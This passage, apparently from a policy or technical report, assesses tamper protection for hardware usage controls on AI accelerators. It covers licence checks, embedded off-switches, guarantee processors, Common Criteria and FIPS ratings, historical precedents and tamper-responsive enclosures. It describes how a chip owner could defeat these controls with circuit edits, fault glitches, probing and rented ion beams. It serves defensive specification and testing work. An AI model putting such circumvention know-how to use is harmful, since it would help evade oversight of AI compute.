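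Petrie's remaining argument, which seems the weakest of the four, is that accelerators use processes below 7 nanometres, whose features are too small for the most common ion-beam tools to resolve. A process's name no longer gives the size of anything on the chip, and even the finest wires repeat at intervals of tens of nanometres. Petrie compares the features with what gallium-ion tools can resolve, but *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) cites a newer kind of tool that can edit with a precision of 5 nanometres. Chip companies also need to repair prototypes made on their latest processes, so toolmakers have a good reason to keep up.

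Two papers disagree about how well optical probing works on chips with small transistors. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* doubts that it works well on the newest chips, and adds that it is slow and usually needs electrical tests first to narrow down where to look. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* argues that comparing the name of a manufacturing process with the resolution of a microscope is misleading, and points out that failure-analysis engineers have probed 10-nanometre chips. Its own experiment recovered complete encryption keys, but from a 60-nanometre chip.

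Neither side has published a test on a current accelerator. A specification should assume that an advanced process makes an attack slower and more expensive, but shouldn't rely on the process alone to prevent one.

### Why Petrie mixes several kinds of block

Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block on the same chip rather than relying on the main block alone, because a sophisticated attacker may have abilities that nobody expects, such as a way to break a signature scheme.

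| Kind of block | What it no longer relies on | What the layout must also protect |
|---|---|---|
| Main block: random challenge and public-key signature | – | – |
| Counter in place of the random number | Random number generator | About 2,000 bits of one-way memory |
| Secret key that the block shares with the authoriser | Public-key cryptography | A 256-bit secret key |
| Long list of secret bits | Any cryptography | 10,000 secret bits |

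The block with a list of secret bits works like a very long password. The authoriser has a copy of the list, and each challenge specifies 50 bits that the licence must contain. With about 100 licences over five years, the licences would reveal at most half of the list. Someone who had collected them all would still have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in a new challenge, which would take around a year at one guess per second.

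A drawback of mixing the blocks is that the last two kinds need secrets, which the main block avoids. Petrie would give every block a different secret, so that reading one doesn't unlock the others. But the secrets would be stored in antifuses, a kind of permanent memory, and researchers have already recovered data from antifuses on another chip. Shields and backside coatings are therefore more useful for these blocks than for the main one.

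Petrie's area figure for the secret-key block also needs checking. Petrie allows 20 square micrometres for a protected encryption circuit at 40 nanometres. This must be a mistake, since the much simpler glitch monitor described earlier would take up 459 square micrometres on a finer process.

Using different kinds of block mainly raises the attacker's fixed cost *F*, because each kind needs its own method of attack. It does so only if every kind controls something the chip needs. For example, if a chip could run usefully with its secret-key blocks locked, an attacker could ignore them. Using several layouts of the same block, as Petrie also suggests, would give auditors more to compare.

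### A guarantee processor on the main die

Besides checking a licence, the guarantee processor in Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG proposal collects measurements such as network traffic, memory contents or counts of operations, and compares them with agreed rules. It can then sign a certificate that the accelerator complied, or restrict the accelerator if it didn't.

This design has more assets to protect than either of Petrie's other designs. The keys for signing certificates and encrypting traffic must stay secret. The rules, the clock, the logs, the wires that carry measurements and the list of parties who can approve a change to the rules must be protected from tampering. Petrie and Aarne want an update to take effect only if enough of these parties sign it, so anyone who could alter the list could rewrite the rules.

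The processor could be a separate part added to a finished accelerator, for example in place of the network card, or a block on the main die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. Petrie and Aarne see several advantages in putting it on the die. Signals that never leave the chip are much harder to alter. The factory makes the processor and the accelerator with the same masks, so nobody can divert accelerators from the supply chain before the processor goes in. Attackers would also probably need something like an ion beam to tamper with the processor, whereas they may be able to disconnect a separate part.

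Much of what the designer gains by putting the guarantee processor on the main die comes from layout defences, which can then protect the processor, the measurement wires and the signal that restricts the accelerator. If the processor is on a separate part, they can protect it but not its connection to the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing the processor near fragile components, such as tamper sensors or communication channels, which would make cutting into the processor risky.

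The processor is much larger than a licence-checking circuit. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip, which is about half a percent of the chip's computing power. A processor that large might be difficult to shield closely. A designer could put the keys, the clock and the final decision in a small, heavily protected core, and run the rest of the checking on two identical processors that compare results.

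OpenTitan would be a natural starting point because its developers already look for exploitable faults before manufacture. *SYNFI* (2022) presents software for this analysis and notes that most earlier tools dealt only with encryption circuits. A guarantee processor has many other parts that an attacker could target.

Some protections work better when the guarantee processor is on a separate chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest buying guarantee processors from several manufacturers and having them vote, so that a back door in one isn't enough to defeat the control. This isn't possible on a single die, because one factory makes all of it. Mixing the processor's circuits in with the accelerator's would also make the processor hard for outsiders to audit, so Petrie and Aarne prefer a distinct block with a published design. A distinct block is also easier to shield, but it loses some of the protection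 that the off-switch gets from being spread throughout the chip.

In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour for stronger guarantees, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the processor's hardware. Disconnecting the processor would therefore cut the accelerator off from the rest of the cluster, in line with the earlier rule that a broken wire should leave the chip locked. Layout protection ends at the edge of the die, so data that travels further needs encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and that encrypting all the traffic to its memory would take about 11%. Dedicated circuits might reduce this overhead.

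The main drawback is the time required. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip companies would need one to four years to add the processor to all the leading accelerator designs. Using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, they estimate that the new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if a manufacturer started work in December 2026, the changeover would come between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne's target was large-scale deployment by 2027, so they recommend that outside developers begin with the network card.

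The estimate assumes that the stock of computing power keeps growing as fast as it has. If growth slowed, the older chips would matter for longer.

### How ready the designs are

Ansari grades 20 governance mechanisms as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". Embedded off-switches, on-chip metering, hardware-enforced licensing and the claims a flexHEG would verify all get "requires R&D", which means they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Chips that prove their status to a remote authority are "near-term" if they build on existing commercial features, but "requires R&D" if they must withstand a state with physical access. Petrie's firmware design falls between these two grades, because its software is close to what already exists but its physical protection is not.

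Ansari grades remote disablement lower on political acceptance, calling it "speculative" because many countries would object to another state being able to switch off their computers. The grades are Ansari's own reading of published work, so secret or commercial projects may be further along.

Ansari considers an enclosed guarantee processor easier to harden than thousands of scattered blocks, but warns that it creates a single point of failure. Adapting the performance counters that GPUs already have would be the cheapest option, but Ansari thinks it would be the weakest against a determined attacker, because the counters are meant for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari therefore suggests using the counters for domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and guarantee processors for international agreements.

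Hardware controls also depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips. Ansari thinks this concentration could fade by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions or 2036 on optimistic ones, and expects the most important mechanisms to take six to eight years or more. These dates are rough, but they leave little time to spare. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that a large share of the world's computing power would remain outside any such scheme in the meantime.

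Two papers from 2026 develop some of the parts in more detail. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) presents a tested circuit description of a kill switch for two open GPU designs. The switch would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area, close to Petrie's estimate for a single security block. Unlike Petrie's main block, it relies on a stored secret key, so a layout designer would have to guard against probing as well as tampering. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* calls a complete shutdown too blunt and instead simulates circuits that slow an accelerator by up to 80%. It assumes that nobody can alter the chip.

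Neither project made a chip, and there seems to be no public red-team test of any of Petrie's designs. The closest physical experiments tested other parts of the problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) measured an Nvidia H200's power consumption to classify what it was running, and included 680 recordings of attempts to mislead the classifier. These results help in assessing one measurement a guarantee processor might use, but not in assessing whether the processor would survive tampering. A talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025) reported tests of a tamper response that destroys the chip.

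Other researchers would monitor AI clusters from outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes tapping a cluster's cables with passive optical splitters, so that neither side has to trust a processor the other might have compromised. This system could be used with existing accelerators, which would need no layout protection. It could provide evidence about what a cluster did, but it wouldn't stop a smuggled chip from running elsewhere.

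The largest obstacle may be that all three designs need the chip company's help, since even the firmware version needs its signature. Nvidia says in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and calls such features a gift to hackers. Its sharpest criticism is of controls that work without the user's knowledge or consent. Licensing needn't be secret, and Petrie's suggestion of requiring several regulators to sign each licence would make licensing harder for one thief or one government to misuse. But a buyer might still lose the use of the chips, so this wouldn't fully answer Nvidia's objection. In September 2026, making chips that need a licence to run was still a proposal, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

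### Which measures suit which design

The table assumes new chips in every case, with the firmware licence check on the main die.

| Measure | Firmware licensing | Embedded off-switch | Guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored wires on the front | Useful over secure boot, the licence check and the halt signal | Hard to fit over thousands of blocks; most useful for blocks with secrets | Very useful over the keys, clock and final decision |
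| Monitored metal on the back | Useful over one small area | Would have to cover the whole chip and let its heat out | Useful over the protected core |
| Disguising signals from light | Only for the key that signs reports | Not needed for the main block; useful for blocks with secrets | Useful for the signing and encryption keys |
| Glitch and laser detectors | Essential, because one fault may be enough | Useful in each block or group, with separate power branches | Essential |
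| Copies placed far apart | Needed for the signature check and the meters | Already part of the design, but copies share any flaw | Needed for the processors that compare results |
| Security logic beside working logic | Useful mainly where the halt signal acts | Central to the design | Useful where data enters and leaves |
| Filling gaps with locked logic | Cheap, because the area is small | Needed around every block | Affordable, but the edges and measurement wires need it too |
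| Problems that layout can't solve | Firmware bugs and stolen signing keys | A flaw in the shared block design and stolen signing keys | Bad rules, software bugs and data that leaves the die |

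## Testing the result, and what the ratings assume about the attacker

A vendor with a shielded usage control will probably offer a certificate as evidence that the shield works. Most such certificates come from two schemes. Under Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating security products, evaluators estimate how much effort a successful attack takes. Under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment, testers mainly check for required features. Both schemes are best known for bank cards and encryption devices, whose owners usually want the protection to work.

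### How Common Criteria scores an attack

*Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guide from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, sets out the scoring rules for chips. An evaluator looks for ways to attack the chip and gives each attack points for what it requires. The points are divided into "identification", which covers working out the attack and showing that it succeeds, and "exploitation", which covers repeating it on another chip by following written instructions.

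| Factor | Points (identification / exploitation) |
|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour 0/0, under a day 1/3, under a week 2/4, under a month 3/6, over a month 5/8, over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0, proficient 2/2, expert 5/4, experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public 0/0, restricted 2/2, sensitive 4/3, critical 6/5, known to only a few people 9/– |
| Chips needed | Under 10: 0/0, under 30: 1/2, under 100: 2/4, over 100: 3/6 |
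| Equipment | None 0/0, standard 1/2, specialised 3/4, bespoke 5/6, several kinds of bespoke 7/8 |

The dash means the guide treats such an attack as impractical. Equipment classes depend mainly on price. "Standard" equipment costs up to €10,000 and "specialised" equipment up to €200,000. Anything more expensive, such as a high-end focused ion beam, is "bespoke". An attack can also score up to 9 identification points if it needs special test chips that the manufacturer controls.

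The evaluator adds up the points. If an attack scores 15 or fewer, the chip gets no rating. At 16 points, the chip resists attackers of "basic" potential; the thresholds for "enhanced-basic", "moderate" and "high" are 21, 25 and 31. On certificates, AVA_VAN.4 stands for moderate and AVA_VAN.5 for high, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a summary of a draft European standard.

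These points come from the February 2025 text. The guide's web page, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists a final version dated December 16, 2025 as the applicable one, so a specification should cite that version.

One of the guide's examples is a simple laser attack that bypasses an authentication check. Developing it takes between a week and a month (3 points), a proficient attacker (2) and specialised equipment (3). The attacker needs only public information and fewer than ten chips, which both score 0, so identification scores 8. Repeating the attack takes less than a week (4), the same skill (2) and the same equipment (4), so exploitation scores 10. The total of 18 gives the chip a basic rating.

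Difficult packaging can raise the score. The same attack scores 21 if the chip is sandwiched inside a stack of packages, and 24 if it is glued to another chip that it needs to function. An accelerator might not get these extra points. ENISA counts standard flip-chip packages as low effort because an attacker can choose the more accessible side, typically the back.

### What a single total hides

Identification points correspond roughly to the fixed cost *F* in the earlier cost inequality, and exploitation points correspond roughly to the cost per chip *c*. Adding them together hides the difference between fixed and per-chip costs, which is very important for usage controls. The table shows two invented attacks that use only public information.

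| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Developing it | Over a month, experts in several fields, 10 to 29 chips, several kinds of bespoke equipment: 5 + 7 + 1 + 7 = 20 | Under a month, one expert, a few chips, bespoke equipment: 3 + 5 + 0 + 5 = 13 |
| Repeating it | Under a day, a proficient person, one chip, standard equipment: 3 + 2 + 0 + 2 = 7 | Under a week, an expert, one chip, bespoke equipment: 4 + 4 + 0 + 6 = 14 |
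| Total | 27 (moderate) | 27 (moderate) |

Attack A is much more dangerous to a usage control because, once somebody has developed it, a technician with cheap tools can unlock at least one chip a day. Attack B requires an expert and an expensive instrument for up to a week each time. A buyer should therefore ask for the two sets of points separately.

A chip with the highest rating can still be attacked successfully. Suppose an expert with a high-end ion beam needs six weeks to develop an attack (5 + 5 + 5) and three weeks to repeat it (6 + 4 + 6). The total is 31, so the chip still rates as high. That level of protection may be acceptable if the owner has to alter every chip, since 100 such instruments would need more than five years to alter 10,000 chips. It isn't acceptable if one successful attack reveals a secret that unlocks all of them.

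Under ENISA's rule for shared secrets, if the identification phase exposes a master key common to all the chips, the exploitation phase generally adds no points. An attack that uses public information and ordinary chips can then score at most 23 points, or 25 with very difficult packaging. A chip with this weakness can't reach the high rating unless the evaluator judges the attack impractical.

The guide treats an attack as impractical if developing it takes 2,000 chips, or fewer for small production runs. But a company with 100,000 accelerators might sacrifice 2,000 to unlock the rest. The limit for repeating an attack, 500 chips, is more reasonable because hardly anyone would ruin 500 accelerators to unlock one.

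### FIPS 140-3 and its top levels

FIPS 140-3, the current edition, has four levels. For physical security, Level 3 broadly requires a strong case or a hard, opaque coating that shows damage, and a circuit that erases the keys if someone opens a cover. Level 4 requires the device to detect someone breaking through its enclosure, erase its keys before the attacker can reach them, and protect itself against extreme temperatures and voltages. Physical security can't be guaranteed in a hostile chip owner's building, and *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*, by the security-module maker Utimaco, calls Level 4 the only level designed for such places.

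The gap between these levels is large. Ross Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* (2020), a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, warns that an attacker can sometimes defeat Level 3 with a Swiss army knife. IBM's engineers originally proposed six levels, but the government adopted only the lowest three and the highest. Many of the better commercial products fell in the gap, at what people in the industry called "level 3.5".

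Few products have reached Level 4. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) gives that rating to the IBM 4770, a security module on a card that plugs into a server. *Cryptographic Testing*, from atsec, the laboratory that tested the 4770, also lists the earlier IBM 4769 at Level 4. But the 4770's certificate is for the older FIPS 140-2, and certificates under that edition became historical on September 21, 2026, according to Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*. Utimaco has described its own CSe-Series as in progress towards Level 4 under the new edition, FIPS 140-3. A buyer who sees "Level 4" in a brochure should therefore check that the certificate is current.

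All of these products are separate security modules, and large processors have received lower ratings. According to atsec, a cryptographic module for Nvidia's Vera processor received a Level 1 certificate on November 23, 2026, and AMD's security coprocessor for its "Turin" server chips received one in 2025. Level 1 requires no physical protection beyond production-quality parts.

This doesn't prove that the chips are easy to attack, since a company may want only the cheapest certificate that its government customers will accept. Some of Apple's key-storage modules are rated Level 2 overall but Level 3 for physical security, so a large commercial chip can qualify for more than the minimum.

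### What confidential computing leaves out

Nvidia, AMD and Intel also sell a protection called confidential computing, which lets customers use a rented server without fully trusting the company that runs it. The processor encrypts the customer's data in memory and signs a statement about the software it is running. A usage control seems to need something similar, because it also requires the chip to keep secrets from whoever has the machine.

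The resemblance does not extend to physical attacks, because all three companies generally exclude sophisticated ones from the threat models for these products. In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to such servers could defeat some of the protections with fairly cheap equipment.

Excluding physical attacks from the threat model is reasonable for cloud computing, because the customer mainly fears hackers and dishonest administrators and may trust the cloud company to guard the building. Under a usage control, the company that guards the building is the suspected attacker. A vendor that bases a control on confidential computing should therefore state which physical attacks it has added to the threat model and provide tests for them.

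### How the owner of AI chips differs from the usual attacker

The table compares the attackers assumed in these rating schemes and in chip-layout research with an owner who wants to escape a usage control. The last column shows whether each difference makes the same defence weaker or stronger against the owner.

| | Usual attacker | Owner of AI chips | Effect on the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | Buys or steals a card, or has the layout for a short time at the factory | Keeps the chips for years in its own building | Weaker |
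| Goal | Usually to read a secret key | Usually to keep a check disabled, sometimes to read a key | Stronger against probes and circuit edits, weaker against faults |
| Number of chips | Often fewer than ten | Possibly thousands, all expensive | Weaker while the owner develops an attack, stronger when the owner repeats it |
| Budget | Often under a few million dollars | Up to $1 billion, or the resources of a state | Weaker |
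| Design data | Public information for attacks on a finished chip, the whole layout for Trojans | A finished chip for a smuggler, perhaps the whole layout for a state | Weaker against a state, about the same against a smuggler |
| Value of one success | One bank account, or every card that shares a key | One chip's computing power, or every chip that shares a key | Stronger if the chips share no secret, weaker if they do |
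| Revoking or replacing | The issuer cancels a card and posts a new one | The owner hides the chip and has no wish to replace it | Weaker |
| Fear of detection | Earns no points in the ratings | Strong for an inspected company, absent for an open adversary | Stronger against the company, weaker against the open adversary |

ENISA gives the example of a smartcard whose keys work only for that card. If the issuer revokes the keys within days of the card being reported missing, an attack that takes a week is useless. With a usage control, nobody reports the chip missing, because the attacker is its owner. Even if the issuer learns of the attack, refusing to send new licences won't stop an accelerator that no longer checks them.

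An accelerator's high price sometimes helps the defender. A smartcard costs about $2, so an attacker can ruin hundreds at little expense. An accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, and its owner wants it to work after the attack. The price makes a risky circuit edit much less attractive, but gives little protection against a glitch that leaves the chip undamaged.

The owner may also be able to practise on a cheaper product. ENISA warns of "sibling products", which share features with the chip under test but may have fewer protections. If an evaluator uses a feature of a special test chip, the manufacturer has to analyse whether a sibling product would give attackers the same feature. If a chip company used the same security block in an accelerator and a gaming card, an attacker could learn how the block works from the gaming card. The designer should either give the two products different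 blocks or assume that the attacker already knows the block well.

The equipment scale is badly out of date for an attacker with a large budget. A high-end ion beam scores as bespoke equipment because of its purchase price, but Anderson says people can rent such instruments for about a hundred dollars an hour. The guide lets evaluators reconsider the class when rental is possible, though. A laboratory worth $100 million earns no more points than one with two or three bespoke instruments.

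The ratings can give too much credit for keeping the design secret. Secrecy is worth up to 9 points in the identification phase, enough to raise a chip from 22 points to 31, or from enhanced-basic to high. Anderson found that almost none of the actual attacks on smartcards used inside information, and that most began with a card bought at retail. Chinese companies were then charging about 30 cents a gate to reconstruct a chip's circuit, or $30,000 for a typical smartcard. Reconstructing a control block with a million gates would cost $300,000 at that price, though probably more for a chip made on a modern process. The buyer of a usage control should ask for a score with no points for secrecy, especially if the manufacturer plans to publish the block for auditors.

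### Earlier cases in which the holder was the attacker

Satellite television is the closest precedent. Broadcasters gave each subscriber a smartcard that produced the keys for the channels they had paid for. Many cards shared a secret, so anyone who extracted it could make and sell copies of the cards.

Anderson recalls that British broadcasts of *Star Trek*, which people across Europe had watched for years, were encrypted in 1993. The programme wasn't legally available in Germany at any price, so many computer science and engineering students there tried to break the cards. Export controls on AI chips also create customers who can't buy legally, and these customers have far more money than the students did.

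Some early pay-TV cards gave access to every channel until the broadcaster sent a message cancelling the ones the customer hadn't bought. Customers fitted a device that discarded those messages. An off-switch that works only when it receives a "stop" command has the same weakness.

The broadcasters then hid spare keys in the cards and switched to them whenever forgeries appeared. This worked until attackers learned to read out a card's whole memory. When the broadcasters moved the cryptography into special circuits, the forgers hired commercial laboratories to reconstruct them. A chip company introduced the first protective mesh in 1995, and attackers eventually learned to get past meshes with ion beams.

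No single chip defence lasted. Anderson partly credits more complicated cards for reducing losses, but says that much of the improvement came from taking legal action against the forgers and coordinating it with the technical measures. The broadcasters could also replace a broken generation of cards fairly quickly and cheaply.

A usage control would have neither advantage in a country that opposes it. Replacing accelerators is expensive, and the courts there may see nothing wrong with unlocking them. Canada, for example, didn't outlaw the sale of forged television cards until 2002.

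Prepaid telephone cards are a precedent for usage meters. The chip in some early cards used a separate power supply to write to memory, and the holder could stop it from recording the units spent by cutting off that supply. Manufacturers responded by generating the supply inside the chip. The designer of an AI meter should likewise avoid depending on anything the board provides.

Bank security modules have a better record. These small computers hold the keys that protect customers' PINs, and their potential attackers include the bank's own staff and maintenance engineers. The IBM 4758, a leading module in the early 2000s, was the first commercial product with a Level 4 rating. Anderson and his students attacked it from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way through its hardware, but they found sequences of ordinary commands that made its banking software reveal PINs and keys.

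The hardware probably lasted because a membrane full of sensing wires surrounded the whole computer, and the computer erased its keys if anyone cut the membrane. The module also had a great advantage over a usage control because the bank wanted it to work. The bank could post a guard, supervise repairs and replace a suspect unit. In an evader's data centre, everyone with access to the chip may be working for the attacker.

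Sony's PlayStation 2, released in 2000, used a cryptographic exchange between its graphics chip and small chips in approved accessories to stop other companies from selling compatible accessories without paying Sony. Those companies needed several years and millions of dollars to get around it. Anderson notes that the exchange was simple, which left few mistakes to exploit, and random, so attackers learned nothing by repeating it. Security circuits are also harder to find among the many transistors of a large chip.

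Several years may be most of a console's commercial life, so Sony's protection could succeed without being permanent. The same might be true of protection for an accelerator that becomes obsolete in five years. But a few million dollars is a small sum for a state or for the billion-dollar project in Petrie's threat model.

### What a credible test would measure

No published standard seems to cover the physical protection of AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues call for protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, but this is a goal, not a test method. The closest proposals adapt the rules for smartcards. OpenPRoT's *Threat Model*, written for an open root-of-trust specification, bases its attacker on the smartcard scoring guide, includes experts with physical access, and treats the design as public. The draft European standard summarised by iTeh Standards covers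 smartcard chips and similar security hardware. Either could help with the small block that contains a usage control, but would need a scale for rating attackers who have thousands of chips.

A test of that block should define success as the owner would, so reaching a shielded wire isn't enough. For a licence check, the testers should have to keep the accelerator running near full speed without a valid licence for several months, through restarts and changes in workload. For a private key, they should have to use the key on a different computer to sign a message chosen by the buyer. The test chips should be made with the accelerator's own manufacturing process and tested with its real power supply and cooling.

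The testers also need more help than a real attacker would get. ENISA expects testing of a new smartcard chip to take about three person-months. Even at $50,000 per person-month, including equipment, that comes to $150,000. Petrie's attacker might spend several thousand times as much. If the testers fail, their failure shows only that *F* is probably more than $150,000. Giving them the design files and special test chips saves them months of work that a richer attacker could pay for.

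Test chips with individual defences switched off would be especially useful. Testers could attack the control with and without its shield and compare how long the attacks take and how many chips they ruin. The difference would show what the shield contributes, which a certificate for the whole chip does not.

If the testers find a successful attack, a different team should repeat it on a batch of untouched chips, using only the written instructions. The buyer could then estimate *c* from the labour, equipment and ruined chips. The batch needn't be large. If the attack ruins all 30 chips in a batch, the buyer can be 95% confident that it succeeds less than 10% of the time. The owner would then use up more than ten accelerators, on average, for each one unlocked.

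If a control relies on the fear of detection, the organisers should mix altered chips with untouched ones and ask inspectors to tell them apart. They should also check that ordinary handling doesn't set off a false alarm. Anderson and colleagues bought security modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived, and note that aircraft holds can be cold enough to set off a temperature alarm.

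The certificate for a usage control has to cover everything the control depends on, including the licence software, secure boot, the alarm response and the signal that stops the accelerator. The IBM 4758's Level 4 rating applied only to its hardware, so the device could hold that rating despite serious software flaws. Anderson also describes a smartcard with a very high Common Criteria rating that covered only its operating system, while the chip underneath had no real defences against probing.

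A regulator should choose the laboratory and pay it. Anderson warns that vendors look for lenient laboratories, and many buyers want only the certificate. This problem would be worse for usage controls, since the customer may prefer a chip whose controls are weak. The regulator could also publish how long the testers had and what they tried. Raspberry Pi's challenge shows why that information matters, since it would have had no winner if it had ended after its first month.

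Any rating will also become outdated as people find new attacks. In 2001 Anderson advised on the design of a security chip with seven metal layers and defences against all the attacks the designers knew about. By 2009 Sergei Skorobogatov, a colleague at Cambridge, could recover its encryption keys from the faint light its transistors gave off, using a detector sold to amateur astronomers. An accelerator may stay in use for five years or more after its test, so the regulator should pay for new tests during that time and decide before the chips go on sale what will happen if they fail one.

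## What enclosures and inspections have to add

Skorobogatov could recover that chip's keys because nothing stopped him from putting its silicon in front of a detector. Layout only arranges what is inside a chip, so it can't keep tools away. It also can't react while the power is off, and it does little to show an inspector that someone has tampered with the chip.

Enclosures and inspections have to do these jobs. An enclosure is a barrier that detects or records attempts to get through it. It can surround one chip, a circuit board, a server tray or a rack, and Petrie and Aarne note that, at the extreme, it could be the whole data centre.

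### Enclosures that respond to tampering

A tamper-responsive enclosure usually has fine conductors running through its walls, like the membrane around the IBM 4758. A monitoring circuit measures their resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone breaks through.

Radio sensing monitors the space inside the enclosure instead of the walls. A transmitter sends a signal, and a receiver measures how the contents reflect it. A probe pushed through a hole changes the reflections. According to Petrie and Aarne, tests of one prototype had used only metallic probes, so it is unclear how well the prototype would detect a plastic or glass tool. The original proposal for such an "anti-tamper radio" assumed that attackers couldn't predict how their actions would change the signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) treats deliberate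 manipulation of the signal as an open problem, and studies enclosures with surfaces whose reflections the defender can change. On an accelerator, fans and moving coolant may also disturb the signal.

Other sensors can detect radiation, laser light, voltage glitches and sudden changes in temperature. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting several sensors each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't disable the enclosure by defeating one circuit.

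A battery keeps the sensors running when the chip is unplugged in storage or in transit, but it will eventually run down. If the enclosure then does nothing, an attacker can wait for the battery to die before opening it. If the enclosure treats a low battery as an attack, an honest owner who leaves accelerators in a warehouse for too long will lose them. A specification should therefore state the battery's life and who may replace it.

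If the attacker wants a secret, the enclosure should erase the keys and confidential data when it detects tampering. The chip's operator also needs to know about the tampering, so Petrie and Aarne propose that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" message and that someone investigate any accelerator that stops sending it.

If the attacker wants to keep using the accelerator without its controls, the enclosure has to disable the chip permanently instead. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

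- **Excess voltage:** capacitors charge during normal use and discharge into critical parts of the chip. This needs no change to the main die, so it suits existing designs.
- **Antifuses:** the designer spreads thousands or millions of permanent memory bits through the chip, which works only while they are in a particular state. An alarm changes them. This is a job for the layout, and nobody can add it later.
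- **Reactive material:** a layer on the chip's surface burns when triggered. Petrie and Aarne call this more experimental.

The BSides Las Vegas talk argued that physical destruction gives stronger guarantees than erasing data, and that existing industrial components could do it more simply than custom materials. That may be true, but a data centre would also have to convince its technicians and insurers that the destructive device is safe to work beside.

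### Enclosures that supply their own key

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit that derives a secret key from tiny differences between manufactured parts. An enclosure PUF uses differences in the enclosure's walls. For example, the chip could measure the electrical properties of a mesh in the walls and turn the results into a key. Drilling through the mesh changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer produce the right key.

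An enclosure PUF needs no battery, because damage done while the power is off remains and stops the chip from recovering its key when it next starts. Without the key, the chip can't sign a location reply or decrypt its data. An enclosure PUF therefore suits controls that depend on a private key, such as location checks and signed usage reports.

It is less suitable for a licence check, which doesn't rely on a secret. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting something the accelerator can't run without, such as its firmware. But if every accelerator uses the same firmware, an attacker who gets one unencrypted copy can load it onto all of them, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Encrypting calibration settings unique to each chip would be better, as long as the attacker couldn't work out new settings.

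Producing the key may also take seconds, while active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. An attack on a running chip could succeed before the next measurement, so Petrie and Aarne would combine the key with active sensors. An attacker might also read the key from wires and registers while the chip uses it, so the enclosure must leave no way to reach them without first destroying the mesh. The enclosure and the chip layout help each other here, because a designer can put the key registers where the chip's own shields are strongest.

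### Seals and cameras

A tamper-evident seal is a physical mark that should be hard to remove and replace without visible damage. It triggers no response on its own, so an inspector who knows what the original looked like has to come back and check it.

Petrie and Aarne think that the seals and round-the-clock cameras used to monitor nuclear materials could be fairly easy to adapt, and data centres typically have cameras already. They also report that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals. Defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed would be much harder than defeating one in a laboratory.

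Cameras can cover the time between inspections, but the owner controls the building and perhaps the recordings. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk by Aarne, therefore proposes combining tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can access, verifiable control over who enters, and signed evidence from the chips about the software they are running. Somebody who wanted to alter an accelerator would then have to defeat all three.

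### Cooling, repairs and false alarms

Most existing security enclosures surround small devices that produce little heat. An Nvidia B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, and all of that heat has to pass out through the enclosure.

If the boundary lies between the chip and its cooler, it has to be very thin and conduct heat very well, as with the backside shields described earlier. If the boundary also surrounds the cooler, air or liquid has to pass through it. Removing 1,200 watts with a coolant that warms by 10 degrees takes about 6,000 litres of air a minute, but only 1.7 litres of water. Liquid cooling may therefore make an enclosure easier to secure, because a narrow pipe leaves less room for tools than an air vent.

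For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the enclosure's vents with metallised foam. The foam blocks any straight path into the enclosure, and a radio sensor can monitor the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, they suggest a sealed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside, so that no pipe leads from the outside to the chip.

Repairs may be a bigger problem than heat. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. That is at most 363 hardware failures, or about one per accelerator every six and a half years. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 accelerators would have up to 11 failures a year and about 55 in five years. A restart would fix some of these, but sealing a rack for life makes sense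 only if it would fix most of them.

Every authorised repair gives an attacker a chance to disguise tampering as maintenance. One alternative is to include spare accelerators and leave broken ones in place. This works better in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, where accelerators connect through central switches, than in the grid that links Google's chips, where one dead chip makes data harder to route.

Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator. But an attacker who opens one gets everything inside. If, hypothetically, getting through an enclosure costs $500,000 and it holds a rack of 72 accelerators, the attack costs less than $7,000 per chip.

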